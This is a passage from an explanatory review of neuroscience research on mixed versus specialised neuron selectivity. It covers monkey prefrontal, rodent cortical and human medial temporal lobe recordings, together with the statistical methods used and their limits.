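High dimensionality doesn't by itself show that a code is hard to read. A population of 24 neurons, each firing in just one of the 24 conditions, would also have a dimensionality of 24. A readout could carry out all 17 million classifications by giving a weight of 1 to the neurons for the "yes" conditions and 0 to the rest, with a threshold of 0.5. Yet every neuron would have a correct label, such as "C, then A, recall task". By the definitions used here, these neurons would have nonlinear mixed selectivity, since each responds to a combination, but they would be as easy to label as the grandmother cells of Lettvin's joke.

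Rigotti and colleagues ruled this out for their recordings. They measured how widely each neuron responded and found that the code was dense. They also found that the neurons with the sparsest responses contributed little to the dimensionality. The dimensions came mostly from neurons that each responded, to different degrees, in many conditions.

Mice seem to use something closer to the tidy code. In *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, a mouse had to combine a remembered cue with what it currently saw to decide whether to turn left or right, which is another exclusive-or problem. Neurons in the back of the cortex combined memory and vision by each responding to a single type of trial, and a fairly small number of them accurately represented the direction of the reward. So an animal can evidently combine variables using neurons that can be labelled.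 The mice and monkeys did different tasks, though, and the recordings come from different parts of the brain, so it isn't clear which of these differences matters.

### Trials on which the monkeys failed

If high dimensionality helps a monkey choose correctly, it should be lower when the monkey gets the answer wrong. The monkeys made too few errors in the recognition task to test this, so Rigotti and colleagues used the recall task, which has 12 conditions. They had enough error trials for 121 of the neurons.

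The dimensionality was close to its maximum of 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. The difference did not come from the number of trials, which was nearly the same for both, or from changes in average firing rate, the variability of single neurons or how widely they responded.

A decoder trained on correct trials identified both objects just as accurately when the monkey was about to make a mistake, so the recordings don't support the explanation that it had forgotten an object or never noticed it. The team then separated each neuron's response into a linear part and a nonlinear part. Dimensionality was still lower on error trials after they removed the linear part, but the difference between correct and error trials almost disappeared after they removed the nonlinear part. So the nonlinear part of the firing, which depends on combinations, had weakened before an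 error, even though the memory of each object was intact.

Rigotti and colleagues suggest that this weakening caused the mistakes, because neurons further along could no longer read out the right response. However, it is unclear why the monkey would need the combinations at this point. To answer correctly, it had to know which object came first and which came second, and both were still decodable. It also had to combine this information with the positions of the three objects in the test display, but that display had not yet appeared.

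The paper's account of how the weakening arises also allows another explanation of the errors. A neuron that mixes its inputs nonlinearly also responds to inputs unrelated to the task, and the paper calls nonlinear mixed selectivity "most useful but also most fragile". If a monkey's attention wandered, its prefrontal cortex might have more irrelevant activity, which would disturb the nonlinear responses first, and the monkey might also make more mistakes. The drop in dimensionality would then be a sign of distraction rather than the cause of the errors.

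### The case for mixing

Fusi and colleagues argue that the same prefrontal neurons must take part in several tasks, partly because a single task engages so many of them. When a monkey learns a demanding task, about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons respond during it. If each neuron could take part in only one task, the monkey would run out of neurons after two or three, but monkeys can learn more tasks than that.

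Mixing also makes new tasks easier to learn. If the population already represents every combination of the relevant variables, the brain can learn a new rule with a very simple procedure that changes only the weights of a readout. Rigotti and colleagues illustrated this by training a simulated neuron to perform a new task using the recorded activity. Without the combinations, the brain would have to change the representation itself, and Tye and colleagues point out that this requires more sophisticated learning. They think high dimensionality is most useful when a population of neurons has little information about which task it will have to support.

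Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, show that nonlinear mixing has another benefit. It can help the brain transmit information reliably even though individual neurons are unreliable. This is compatible with calling it fragile, because the two claims concern different disturbances. Johnston and colleagues address variability in the neurons' own firing, whereas Rigotti and colleagues meant irrelevant signals mixed in with the relevant ones.

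*The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* (2025) also mentions that mixed selectivity lets a population represent several variables with little interference between their readouts. Purely selective neurons can do this too, so this benefit is a weaker reason for mixed selectivity.

Mixing also has drawbacks. Tye and colleagues note that pure neurons can carry the same information as linear mixed ones while using less energy. Nonlinear mixing also can't cover every variable an animal might need. Twenty variables with two values each produce about a million combinations, and reaching the maximum dimensionality would take at least that many neurons. If the variables belong to two separate tasks with ten each, about 2,000 neurons are enough. Tye and colleagues therefore propose that brain rhythms and chemical signals such as dopamine select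 which variables to mix at any moment. They also acknowledge that mixing every detail makes it harder to generalise to new situations.

Mixed selectivity on its own is weak evidence of a function, because any neuron that adds up signals from different sources and responds nonlinearly to the total is likely to mix them. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* used a simulated network of 1,000 units as a model of the prefrontal cortex, and 99.9% of the units showed mixed selectivity. The drop in dimensionality before errors is better evidence, since it links the mixing to what the monkey did, but it still doesn't show that mixing exists because it is useful.

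### How far the monkey data go

The two monkeys had trained on the task before the recordings, and training may have changed how their neurons responded. The recordings can't show how much mixed selectivity there would be in an animal new to the task, or in one moving freely.

The measured dimensionality also can't exceed the number of conditions. Reaching 24 with 24 conditions therefore shows that the neurons had at least that much capacity for this task, not how much they have in general. Fusi and colleagues advise experimenters to use as many conditions as they can while still repeating each one often enough to measure it. Counting the distinct conditions can be difficult. In one experiment they discuss, monkeys reached towards targets at 27 locations. If the neurons respond in nearly the same way to each group of three neighbouring targets, there are only about nine distinct conditions.

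Rigotti and colleagues also combined neurons recorded at different times by matching trials of the same condition and treating the result as one population. This loses any fluctuations that neurons share on a particular trial. Such fluctuations can make decoding harder or leave it unaffected, depending on their direction. The team found that ignoring these correlations made little difference to decoding, but they could check this only for neurons recorded together.

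Pooling matters more for the error trials. A pooled "error" combines neurons recorded during different mistakes, possibly made for different reasons. The activity during each mistake might have been rich, but if it differed from one mistake to the next, a readout trained on some errors would fail on others and the measured dimensionality would be lower.

The main limitation of this study is that nobody changed the neurons' firing. To show that the nonlinear part of the response matters, an experimenter would have to weaken it while leaving the memory of each object intact, then see whether the monkey made more mistakes. Fusi and colleagues cite a drug experiment in which a moderate dose of amphetamine improved the separation of high-dimensional activity in prefrontal cortex and a higher dose reduced it, but amphetamine changes much else in the brain. In the mouse study, researchers switched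 off areas of cortex and found that some were necessary for the task, but this doesn't show that the mixed neurons in those areas matter.

### What an observer could read

Many of these neurons cannot be read individually, at least in terms of the experiment's three variables. An accurate description of the neuron that responded to A and D would have to include both objects, their position, the object that came before them and the upcoming test. Fusi and colleagues write that the activity of a single mixed neuron "doesn't mean anything by itself".

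Some neurons that look mixed might look pure under a different choice of variables. Tye and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise. It counts as mixed if the variables are writing and speech, but pure if the variable is praise. *Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search* describes a rival account in which neurons represent quantities useful for the task, such as the expected value of an action, instead of arbitrary mixtures. If that account is right, some neurons that look mixed represent a simple quantity that nobody has tested for.

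Some evidence suggests that pure neurons and simple codes exist alongside mixed ones. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024), monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Some prefrontal neurons responded only to number, some only to the decision, and others to combinations. The population first represented the numbers in detail, then the decision in a few dimensions that did not depend on which numbers the monkey had seen.

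All three variables in the memory task could be decoded with close to 100% accuracy. But the high dimensionality that makes decoding so successful also makes it less informative. If a linear readout can perform any of 17 million classifications, it can identify the task type, and it can equally well identify whether a trial belongs to a random set of 12 conditions. Successfully decoding the task type therefore doesn't show that the monkey's brain treats it as a category.

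The recordings give little reason to think that an observer could read the population's activity without labels. Suppose an observer received the firing rates sorted into 24 unnamed clusters. If the clusters were all equally far apart, their arrangement would give no hint that 12 of them belonged to the recall task. The real arrangement may be less uniform, because the neurons also responded linearly to separate variables, which could pull related conditions closer together. Even so, the observer would have had a lot of help, because someone who knew the task had already decided which trials counted as repeats of the same condition.

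## How common specialised neurons are

The 237 neurons from the monkeys' memory task came from one part of the prefrontal cortex, so they can't show whether most neurons elsewhere are mixed. Even where most neurons are mixed, they might fall into a few groups, with the neurons in each group responding to the same mixture of features. An observer could then describe the groups instead of thousands of individual cells.

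In *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (2022), Kaufman, Benna and colleagues call a population categorical if its neurons form distinct groups, with similar response profiles within each group, and category-free if they don't. In the example of keys and borders, a neuron's profile could be the spikes per second that a key adds and the spikes per second that a red border adds. Each neuron is then a point on a graph. In a categorical population, the points might form clumps near (10, 0) and (0, 10), but in a category-free one they scatter across the graph.

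Neurons can form categories without being pure. For example, a clump at (6, 4) would be a group of neurons that all mix the picture and the border in the same way. A population without categories also contains some nearly pure neurons by chance. If the points are spread evenly in all directions around the origin, 22% of them are within 10 degrees of an axis, and for those neurons the weaker effect is less than a fifth of the stronger one. An experimenter who kept only these neurons would report "key cells" and "red cells" in a population that has no groups.

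### Groups in the frontal cortex of rats

Some of the best evidence for groups outside sensory cortex comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobe involved in economic choices. In 2019, Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues recorded neurons there while rats chose between two sides, based on what they sensed and what they had learned about reward size. According to Kaufman and colleagues, the team first showed that the neurons' response profiles were more alike than random mixing would produce. The team then sorted the neurons into groups, checked that the groups were stable, and found that each corresponded to only a few decision variables, such as the rat's confidence, the size of the reward or the overall value of an option.

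The team also found that neurons sending signals to the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, belonged specifically to the "value" group. This makes the grouping more convincing, because where a neuron sends its signals is a separate fact from how it responds during the task.

*Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* (Hocker, Brody and colleagues, 2021) also reports clear groups of neurons in rat orbitofrontal cortex. The rats heard clicks and saw flashes that indicated how likely and how large the reward would be on each side. But every variable in the task could be decoded from every group, so identifying a group was not enough to tell what it encoded. Kaufman and colleagues suggest testing whether the same is true of the groups from 2019.

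Onken, Xie and colleagues (2019) used a different method in *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex*. Their algorithm sorts the neurons twice, once without reference to any variable and once by the variables the neurons might encode, and measures how well the two sortings agree. They too concluded that the encoding is categorical.

### A test for groups

In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues used one method and one task to look for groups of neurons across the mouse cortex. They posted the paper as a preprint in November 2024, and Nature published it in 2026 as *Rarely categorical and highly separable*. The detailed figures below come from the preprint, which covers 13,733 neurons from 43 regions. A later version gives the number of neurons as more than 14,000.

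The recordings came from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members all trained mice on the same task. A picture appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse earned a drop of water by turning a wheel to bring the picture to the centre. In some blocks of trials, 80% of the pictures appeared on the left, and in others 80% appeared on the right.

The test for groups had five steps:

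1. Fit a regression that predicts each neuron's firing from eight variables: the type of block, the picture's side and contrast, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. This gives each neuron eight numbers, so it becomes a point in an eight-dimensional space.
2. Use a standard algorithm, k-means, to divide a region's neurons into a chosen number of groups of nearby points.
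3. Give the division a silhouette score. If a neuron's average distance from the others in its group is *a* and its distance from the nearest other group is *b*, its score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. With distances of 2 and 5, the score is 0.6. Average over the neurons, try different numbers of groups and keep the best result.
4. Generate the same number of artificial neurons from a single bell-shaped cloud with the same centre and overall shape as the real one, then repeat steps 2 and 3 on them. Do this many times.
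5. Count how many standard deviations the real score lies above the average artificial score. This is the z-score.

The artificial neurons are essential because k-means divides any cloud of points into groups, and a stretched cloud can get a high silhouette score even if it has no distinct groups. In one prefrontal region, for example, k-means produced one group that seemed to follow whisker movements and another that seemed to follow a combination of the side the picture appeared on and the mouse's choice. The artificial neurons scored just as well, so the team did not count this region as categorical.

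### Where the groups were

The team tested only regions with at least 50 suitable neurons, which left about 20 of the 43. The three that passed were the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and the part of the primary somatosensory cortex that handles touch from the forelimb. These are among the first cortical areas to receive signals from the senses.

Even there, the groups were not well separated and did not match the regions' names. The groups in visual cortex depended on the type of block, whisker movement, the picture's contrast and the mouse's choice, while those in auditory cortex depended on the reward and whisker movement. "Visual neuron" would be an incomplete label for many of the cells in the visual groups.

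Posani and colleagues also ranked the regions from sensory to cognitive, using a published map of the connections between them. The z-scores tended to fall towards the cognitive end, with a correlation of −0.63. To check that the result did not depend on the regression, they repeated the test using each neuron's average firing rate in 16 conditions and found a correlation of −0.62.

Groups reappeared when the team pooled neurons from several regions that had shown none on their own. The z-score was about 7 for the touch and movement regions and about 5 for a set of regions near the midline. The pooled prefrontal regions still showed no significant grouping, but pooling all the cortical regions that had shown no groups individually did produce it. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute adds in *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades* that a neuron's responses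 reveal with surprising accuracy which large division of the cortex it belongs to. Lorenzo Posani compares this to a map of voters, which shows clear blocs from a distance but a mixture of opinions in each neighbourhood.

The pooled results show that the method can detect groups when they exist, but it may still miss weak groups in a single region, because the same degree of grouping is harder to distinguish from chance in a smaller sample. Kaufman and colleagues warn that such tests quickly lose power as the number of dimensions grows, and a region with little more than 50 neurons in eight dimensions is hard to test. If a region fails the test, either any groups in it are weak or the sample was too small to reveal them.

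### Diversity and separability

Grouping limits how many independent directions a population's activity can spread over. If 1,000 neurons form three groups and the members of each group respond identically, the population can do no more than three neurons could. Posani and colleagues worked out what happens when the members differ. For M conditions and k groups at random positions, the maximum dimensionality is

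D = M × k(1 + σ²)² / [1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²],

where σ measures how much the neurons within a group vary. With 16 conditions and three groups of identical neurons, D is 2.4. If σ rises to 1, D rises to 6.6.

Dimensionality here is the participation ratio, which gives less weight to directions in which the activity varies little. If the variances along the independent directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, it equals

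(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three directions with equal variance give a value of 3, but variances of 10, 1 and 1 give only 1.4.

In the recordings, regions with stronger grouping did have lower dimensionality, with a correlation of −0.75. The formula also predicted the actual values fairly well once the team merged conditions that a linear readout could not tell apart. The number of conditions left ranged from 5 in one somatosensory region to 16 in a motor region.

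The team also measured separability, with a different result. They repeatedly split each region's distinct conditions at random into two equal sets and calculated the share of splits that a linear readout could make. This share was about 90% or more in almost every region, including the primary visual cortex, where neurons in the same group still differed enough to keep the conditions separable.

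So grouping lowered the participation ratio but hardly affected what a linear readout could do. The 90% figure comes from a fairly lenient test. A division counted as a success if the readout was right on at least 65% of trials, where chance is 50%, and the team had already merged the conditions that were hardest to tell apart.

### Why studies reach different answers

The way researchers choose which neurons to record can make specialised neurons look common. According to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Liam Paninski, one of the senior researchers on the mouse study, argues that studies documenting specialised neurons typically use a single electrode and so can overlook quieter neighbours that respond to a range of things. Newer probes record many neurons at once, which reduces this bias.

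This bias could explain many reports of single striking neurons. It is a weaker explanation for groups found by testing a whole recorded population, as they were in the rats.

The mouse study's selection rules could have the opposite effect. The study left out neurons that averaged less than half a spike per second, and its test for groups also left out neurons whose activity the regression predicted poorly. Both rules could exclude a neuron that is silent except in rare circumstances. The Jennifer Aniston neuron, which averaged 0.02 spikes per second before a picture appeared, would probably not have qualified.

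The result can also depend on the statistical test. Two common tests, PAIRS and ePAIRS, compare the angles between neurons' response profiles with the angles expected from random mixing. PAIRS assumes that random mixing would spread the profiles in a round cloud. If most neurons in an area respond strongly to movement, the cloud will be stretched in that direction, and PAIRS may find structure even if the neurons don't form groups. ePAIRS accounts for the stretching, so it is less likely to classify neurons as categorical. But the choice of test is unlikely to explain the conflict between the rat and mouse results, because Hirokawa and colleagues used ePAIRS and Posani and colleagues modelled their artificial neurons on it.

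The choice of variables is a more likely cause. Kaufman and colleagues also note that the same neuron can look mixed under one choice of variables and pure under another. Confidence helped define the groups in rats, but it was not among the eight variables in the mouse study. The check with 16 conditions relies less on such choices, but it can reveal a group only if its members respond differently from other neurons in those conditions.

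Neurons that appear pure can also turn out to be mixed when analysed with more flexible statistics. In the medial entorhinal cortex, which helps animals navigate, a study that made fewer assumptions about the shape of neurons' responses found many more cells that combined position, head direction and running speed than earlier work had. It still found some cells that responded to only one of the three.

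Some analyses assume that each neuron is specialised. Livi, Zhang and colleagues (*The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, 2026) first found that two layers of mouse orbitofrontal cortex represent decision variables differently, using an analysis that allowed each neuron only one variable. They later removed this restriction and reached the same conclusion about the layers. Their account of the circuit therefore does not depend on whether the neurons are categorical, and is not evidence that they are.

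Finally, the task may affect how neurons respond. The mice had practised one fairly simple task, often continuing after they had learned it. Posani and colleagues acknowledge that recordings from several harder tasks might reveal more groups, as results from some simulated networks suggest. Their study is strong evidence that specialised groups are uncommon within regions of mouse cortex during this task, at least for the variables they measured. It doesn't refute the evidence for such groups in rats, which were doing a different task.

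### Names for neurons

A name such as "value neuron" is safest as shorthand for the finding that, in a particular task, a neuron's firing followed value more closely than the other variables tested. The name misleads when people take it to mean that the neuron does nothing else, or that the brain relies only on neurons with that name. Kaufman and colleagues note that position can still be decoded from the hippocampus when researchers leave out all the place cells. Benjamin Hayden of Baylor College of Medicine told The Transmitter that his team found a diverse population of neurons involved when animals made risky choices, although weighing two options supposedly depends on a cluster of value neurons.

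The eight numbers from the regression would describe most neurons in the mouse study more accurately. That description is still far from complete, because the regression explained an average of only 16% of the variation in firing across all the neurons. The rest could be random or could reflect things that nobody measured.

This evidence doesn't establish how common specialised neurons are in people. The mouse study covered only the cortex, not the hippocampus or amygdala, where researchers have found many of the concept cells, and its task included nothing like a familiar person. In 2026, the mouse study's team was just starting to look for similar results in humans with Ueli Rutishauser's group at Caltech.

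The test for groups could miss specialised neurons in the medial temporal lobe, because specialised neurons don't have to form groups. Suppose an experimenter records 100 concept cells and each one responds to a different person. No two cells have the same response profile, so the test would find no groups, even though every cell is highly specialised. To find groups, the experimenter would need to record several cells that respond to the same person, which is difficult when each neuron responds to so few of the things a patient knows.

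## Content and context in the human medial temporal lobe

In most of the recordings behind the idea of concept cells, patients looked at pictures. The experimenters varied the photograph of Jennifer Aniston but not the situation. If a neuron responded to her in one situation and not in another, it would have nonlinear mixed selectivity, like many neurons in monkey prefrontal cortex, and her name would be an incomplete label for it. This is a real possibility, because hippocampal neurons in rodents and monkeys often change their responses when the surroundings or the task change.

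### Two stories about one person

In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested this with short stories. They recorded 737 units from the hippocampus and amygdala of nine patients over 21 sessions. For each session they chose two people, or sometimes two places, and wrote two stories about each. At least one of the two had evoked a response earlier. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas and runs into the actor Jackie Chan, who likes the narrator's colourful shirt. The other story about Chan had a different time, place and ending. After going through all four stories, the patient saw only the picture that stood for the time, such as Christmas, and had 12 seconds to retell the rest. The team repeated this 10 to 15 times.

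While patients were learning the stories, 33 units responded more to one of the two people or places than to the other. For 32 of them (97%), the response did not differ significantly between the two stories about the preferred item. The team had usable recordings of the retelling for 22 of the 33 units, and none of these units' responses differed between stories. But six of the 22 no longer clearly distinguished the two people or places during the retelling, so only 16 had a clear response to compare.

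Failing to find a difference is weak evidence when there are so few trials. Rey and colleagues therefore ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out any difference larger than a chosen margin. At least 95% of the comparisons that had shown no difference passed these tests. A decoder using all the units in a session picked the right story out of four on only 39% of trials, where chance is 25%. Another decoder identified the person or place on 84% of trials. Identifying the person or place that accurately and then guessing between the two stories involving them would give 42%, so the four-way decoder evidently picked up nothing about the story beyond the person or place.

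None of the other 704 units distinguished the stories during learning either. At the team's 1% threshold, about seven should have passed by chance, so the procedure was probably stricter than that threshold suggests and may have missed weak effects.

On this account, a memory of meeting Chan at the waterfalls consists of Chan neurons and waterfall neurons firing together, with each neuron still representing the same concept. Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their patients imagined a scene linking an animal to two pictures of faces or places, and later tried to recall the pictures on seeing the animal. Of 585 hippocampal neurons, 136 fired unusually strongly both when the patient imagined a particular scene and when they recalled it. This was more than expected by chance, even after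 the team excluded responses to the animal itself. In a second experiment, the team showed all the pictures again afterwards to identify neurons that responded to a single picture. After the team excluded those responses, 38 of 216 neurons still seemed to represent a whole episode.

Arruda and Quian Quiroga object that patients imagined and recalled each scene only once, and may have had the same concept in mind both times. If a patient imagined the tiger in her grandmother's kitchen, a neuron for her grandmother would fire both times, even though the experiment never showed her grandmother's picture. Unlike the Jackie Chan experiment, this one did not compare two scenes involving the same person. The link to memory is also uncertain, because Kolibius and colleagues found no difference between remembered and forgotten scenes in how many neurons behaved this way once they accounted for the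 smaller number of forgotten scenes.

### Five questions about four pictures

In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) changed what the patient had to do with a picture, whereas the stories had changed only the background to a person. They recorded 3,109 neurons from the amygdala, hippocampus, entorhinal cortex and parahippocampal cortex of 16 patients. Each trial began with one of five questions: "Bigger?", "Last seen in real life?", "Like better?", "Brighter?" and either "Older?" or "More expensive?". The patient then saw two of four pictures, one after the other, and pressed a key to choose the answer. Over 300 trials, each of the 20 combinations of picture and question came up 30 times.

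For each neuron, the team counted spikes between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds after a picture appeared and ran a two-way analysis of variance. This is like examining a table of the neuron's 20 average spike counts, with a row for each picture and a column for each question. The neuron has a main effect of picture if the row averages differ by more than trial-to-trial variability would produce, and a main effect of question if the column averages do. It has an interaction if adding a picture effect to a question effect cannot reproduce the 20 averages. The analysis sorts neurons into the same three kinds as the regression for keys and borders. At the team's threshold of 0.001, about three of the 3,109 neurons should show each effect by chance.

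| What the firing depended on | Neurons | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 511 | Pure |
| Question only | 119 | Pure |
| Picture and question, as separate effects | 55 | Linear mixed |
| Particular combinations of picture and question | 50 | Nonlinear mixed |
| No effect above the threshold | 2,374 | None detected |

A main effect of picture appeared in 597 neurons, 524 of which had no main effect of question. A main effect of question appeared in 200 neurons, including those that also had a main effect of picture. One neuron fired to a picture of a biscuit whatever the question was. Another fired to all four pictures, but only when the question was "Older?". A third fired only to a picture of a train, and only when the patient was judging brightness.

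A strict threshold can hide mixed selectivity, because a neuron with a strong picture effect and a weak question effect counts as "picture only". Bausch and colleagues checked this by measuring the size of each effect in every neuron, as a share of the variation in firing left after setting the other effects aside. Averaged by patient, the share was 11.4% for pictures, 5.9% for questions and 3.6% for their interaction. With shuffled labels, it was 3.4% for each. Particular combinations of picture and question therefore explained very little of the variation, even when the average included neurons that had missed the threshold.

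The team also trained a linear readout on 151 question neurons pooled from different sessions, and it identified the question 87% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When they trained it on responses to one picture and tested it on responses to the other three, it was still right 76% of the time. If all the question neurons had been like the one that fired only to the train, the readout would have failed on the new pictures. A readout of 151 picture neurons identified the picture more than 99% of the time, even when tested on questions absent from its training.

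These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the team chose neurons that had shown the same effects in the same recordings. Readouts that used all the neurons from a single session identified the question only 26% of the time.

### Where picture and question overlap

Picture neurons and question neurons were largely separate groups, but they overlapped more than expected by chance. In the hippocampus, 37 of the 174 picture neurons (21%) also had a main effect of question, compared with 70 of the other 962 neurons (7%). If the two properties were unrelated, about 16 of the 174 would have had both. The amygdala showed a similar pattern at lower rates, with a main effect of question in 8% of picture neurons and 2% of other neurons. The differences in the other two regions were not significant. The hippocampus also contained 26 of the 50 neurons that responded to particular combinations of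 picture and question, and 18 of those 26 were picture neurons.

A picture is therefore an adequate label for about four in five of the hippocampal picture neurons, at least across these five questions. The rest need a label that includes the question. Bausch and colleagues suggest that information about items and contexts converges in the hippocampus, which could produce this overlap. The overlap could also arise because effects are easier to detect in neurons with clear signals, which makes those neurons more likely to pass both tests. A unit that combines spikes from a picture neuron and a question neuron would also look mixed.

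If separate neurons represent the train and the question, something has to connect them. In pairs of an entorhinal picture neuron and a hippocampal question neuron, the question neuron tended to fire about 40 milliseconds after the picture neuron. This happened during and after the experiment but not before it, as expected if the task had strengthened connections between them. But only four patients had suitable pairs, and the effect was significant in just two of those patients.

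The choice of pictures makes the overall counts harder to interpret. The team picked the four pictures because neurons had responded to them in a screening session earlier that day. In the *Peer Review File* that Nature published with the study, one referee objected that this inflated the number of picture neurons and might favour neurons indifferent to context. Suppose a neuron responds to a hamburger only when the patient is judging prices. It would not have responded during screening, so the team would have had no reason to choose the hamburger.

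The team agreed that screening had inflated the number of picture neurons. To address the second concern, they trained a readout on data from the main experiment and tested it on data from the screening session, where it identified the pictures about as well as it had in the experiment. This is good evidence that the picture neurons responded to the same pictures during passive viewing and the comparison task, but the test cannot detect neurons that the screening missed.

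Neurons for particular combinations could be numerous. If they are as selective about pictures as concept cells are thought to be, each would respond to perhaps 0.5% of the things a patient knows. Four pictures chosen to suit other neurons would then include a suitable one for only about 2% of these neurons, so the 50 combination neurons might come from a much larger group. Because the team deliberately chose pictures that suited the picture neurons, the ratio of 597 to 50 is a poor guide to how common each kind is in the brain.

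### Whether a question counts as a context

Another referee doubted that the question neurons represented context. A patient asked "Bigger?" may pay attention only to size, so neurons whose firing differs between questions might be responding to the feature the patient is attending to.

The team replied that these neurons already distinguished the questions before any picture appeared, when there was no size or price to attend to. In every region except the parahippocampal cortex, readouts trained on activity during the question also worked while the pictures were on the screen. Information about the question lasted until the patient answered. This makes it unlikely that the neurons simply respond to a visual feature. But a patient can prepare to judge size as soon as the question appears, so "preparing to judge size" remains a possible label.

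The first revision did not satisfy the referee, who pointed out that a shopper can be asked to buy or to taste something in the same supermarket. The dispute ended when the team narrowed its claim. At another referee's suggestion, they adopted a distinction from the psychology of memory between interactive context, which changes how someone processes an item, and independent context, such as the restaurant where one meets a friend. The experiment's questions are interactive contexts. The third referee still thought the experiment too narrow for the paper's broad claims, and called it a "solid contribution that is not paradigm-shifting".

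This distinction may explain why the two studies disagree about neurons other than concept cells. About 6% of the neurons recorded by Bausch and colleagues had a main effect of question. If story neurons were similarly common, Rey and colleagues should have found roughly 45 among the 704 units that did not distinguish the people or places, but they found none during learning. The stories were closer to independent contexts, since the patient did not have to treat Jackie Chan differently at the waterfalls. The amount of data may also matter, since each question preceded 120 picture presentations, while each story occurred at most 15 times. Nobody has yet tested the same neurons with both kinds of context.

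### From pictures to a treasure hunt

The five questions all belonged to one task. In *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations*, Donoghue, Cao and colleagues (2023) compared two very different tasks. They recorded 1,173 neurons in five patients over 22 sessions. Patients first watched a series of pictures and pressed a key whenever one repeated. They then navigated a virtual beach, opened four treasure chests in turn and tried to remember where they had found each item. The team sorted the spikes from both tasks together to follow the same neurons across them.

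Some of the neurons that changed their firing when a picture appeared in the first task also responded when a chest opened to reveal an item. This was true of 31 of 102 neurons in the sessions with faces and 15 of 69 in the sessions with objects.

Other neurons seemed to change what they represented. Of the 69 neurons that responded to pictures of objects, 17 also fired differently during the treasure hunt depending on whether the patient was heading for the first, second, third or fourth chest. About nine would be expected to do so if the two properties were unrelated. But in the sessions with faces, 18 neurons had both properties, close to the 16 expected by chance.

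This comparison is weak evidence that concept cells change what they represent, because the neurons responded to pictures in general rather than to one person, and the excess appeared in only one version of the experiment. Donoghue and colleagues distinguish their finding from mixed selectivity because each neuron represents one thing at a time. But if the task counts as one of the variables, a neuron that responds to pictures in one task and to the order of chests in another has nonlinear mixed selectivity.

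### Thinking about something that is not on the screen

A concept cell can also fire when its item is out of sight. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) used the same five questions with 12 patients. They identified 61 concept neurons. Each responded to only one of the four pictures and fired more to questions that named that item than to other questions.

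Of the 61 neurons, 33 also fired to pictures of other things when the patient had to compare them with the neuron's preferred item. For example, one neuron that responded to a tie fired again while a strawberry was on the screen if the strawberry followed the tie and the patient had to compare the two. It did not respond to the strawberry when the patient was only counting red crosses shown between the pictures or comparing the strawberry with something other than the tie. Across the neurons, this second response came about 400 milliseconds later than the usual one. Across all the concept neurons, the late firing was reliable for questions about the things themselves, such as "Bigger?", but not for the question about the brightness of the pictures.

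The tie neuron's selectivity looks mixed if the variables are the pictures and the instructions, but it may be pure if the variable is whether the patient is thinking about a tie. In that case, "tie" is still a good label, but an observer can no longer tell from the neuron's firing what the patient is looking at.

A concept neuron's silence can also be misleading. In one version of the task, the question named an item, patients compared it with each of two pictures, and only a prompt at the end told them which comparison to report. When the first picture showed their preferred item, concept neurons on average fell silent before the prompt, then fired again about half a second after it if the prompt referred back to that picture. Patients had to remember the first comparison throughout, but an observer watching only these neurons would have seen no sign of that memory during the silence.

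## Abstract variables in mixed populations

In the patients of Bausch and colleagues, a readout of the question that worked for one picture also worked for the others, as one would expect when pictures and questions mostly activate separate neurons. But a readout can also work in new conditions when every neuron has mixed selectivity, as long as the population's activity patterns are suitably arranged.

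### A square and a tetrahedron

The example's four conditions, a cup or key with a blue or red border, divide evenly into pairs in three ways: by picture, by border, or by the exclusive-or rule, which groups the key in blue with the cup in red. The table shows firing rates in spikes per second for code B, whose two neurons had no correct labels, and for a new code C with three neurons.

| Picture and border | Code B, neuron 1 | Code B, neuron 2 | Code C, neuron 1 | Code C, neuron 2 | Code C, neuron 3 |
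|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, blue | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Key, blue | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Cup, red | 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Key, red | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The four points of code B form a square. A straight line can separate the cups from the keys, or the blue borders from the red ones. It cannot make the exclusive-or division, which separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

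Suppose an experimenter trains a readout to identify the picture using only trials with a blue border. The readout adds the two firing rates, which gives 5 for the cup and 15 for the key, and compares the total with a threshold of 10. The totals are the same with a red border, so the readout also works on red-border trials, which were not used in training.

The four points of code C are all equally far apart and form a tetrahedron. A linear readout can make all three divisions, since each neuron provides one of them. Neuron 2 has a perfect label, because it fires only to keys. But a picture readout trained on the blue trials fails on the red ones. In the blue trials, neurons 1 and 2 both go from 0 to 10 when a key replaces the cup, and nothing in those trials shows that only neuron 2 will do the same in the red ones. The readout therefore weights them equally and sets its threshold at 10.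 With a red border, the total is 10 for both the cup and the key, so the readout cannot tell them apart.

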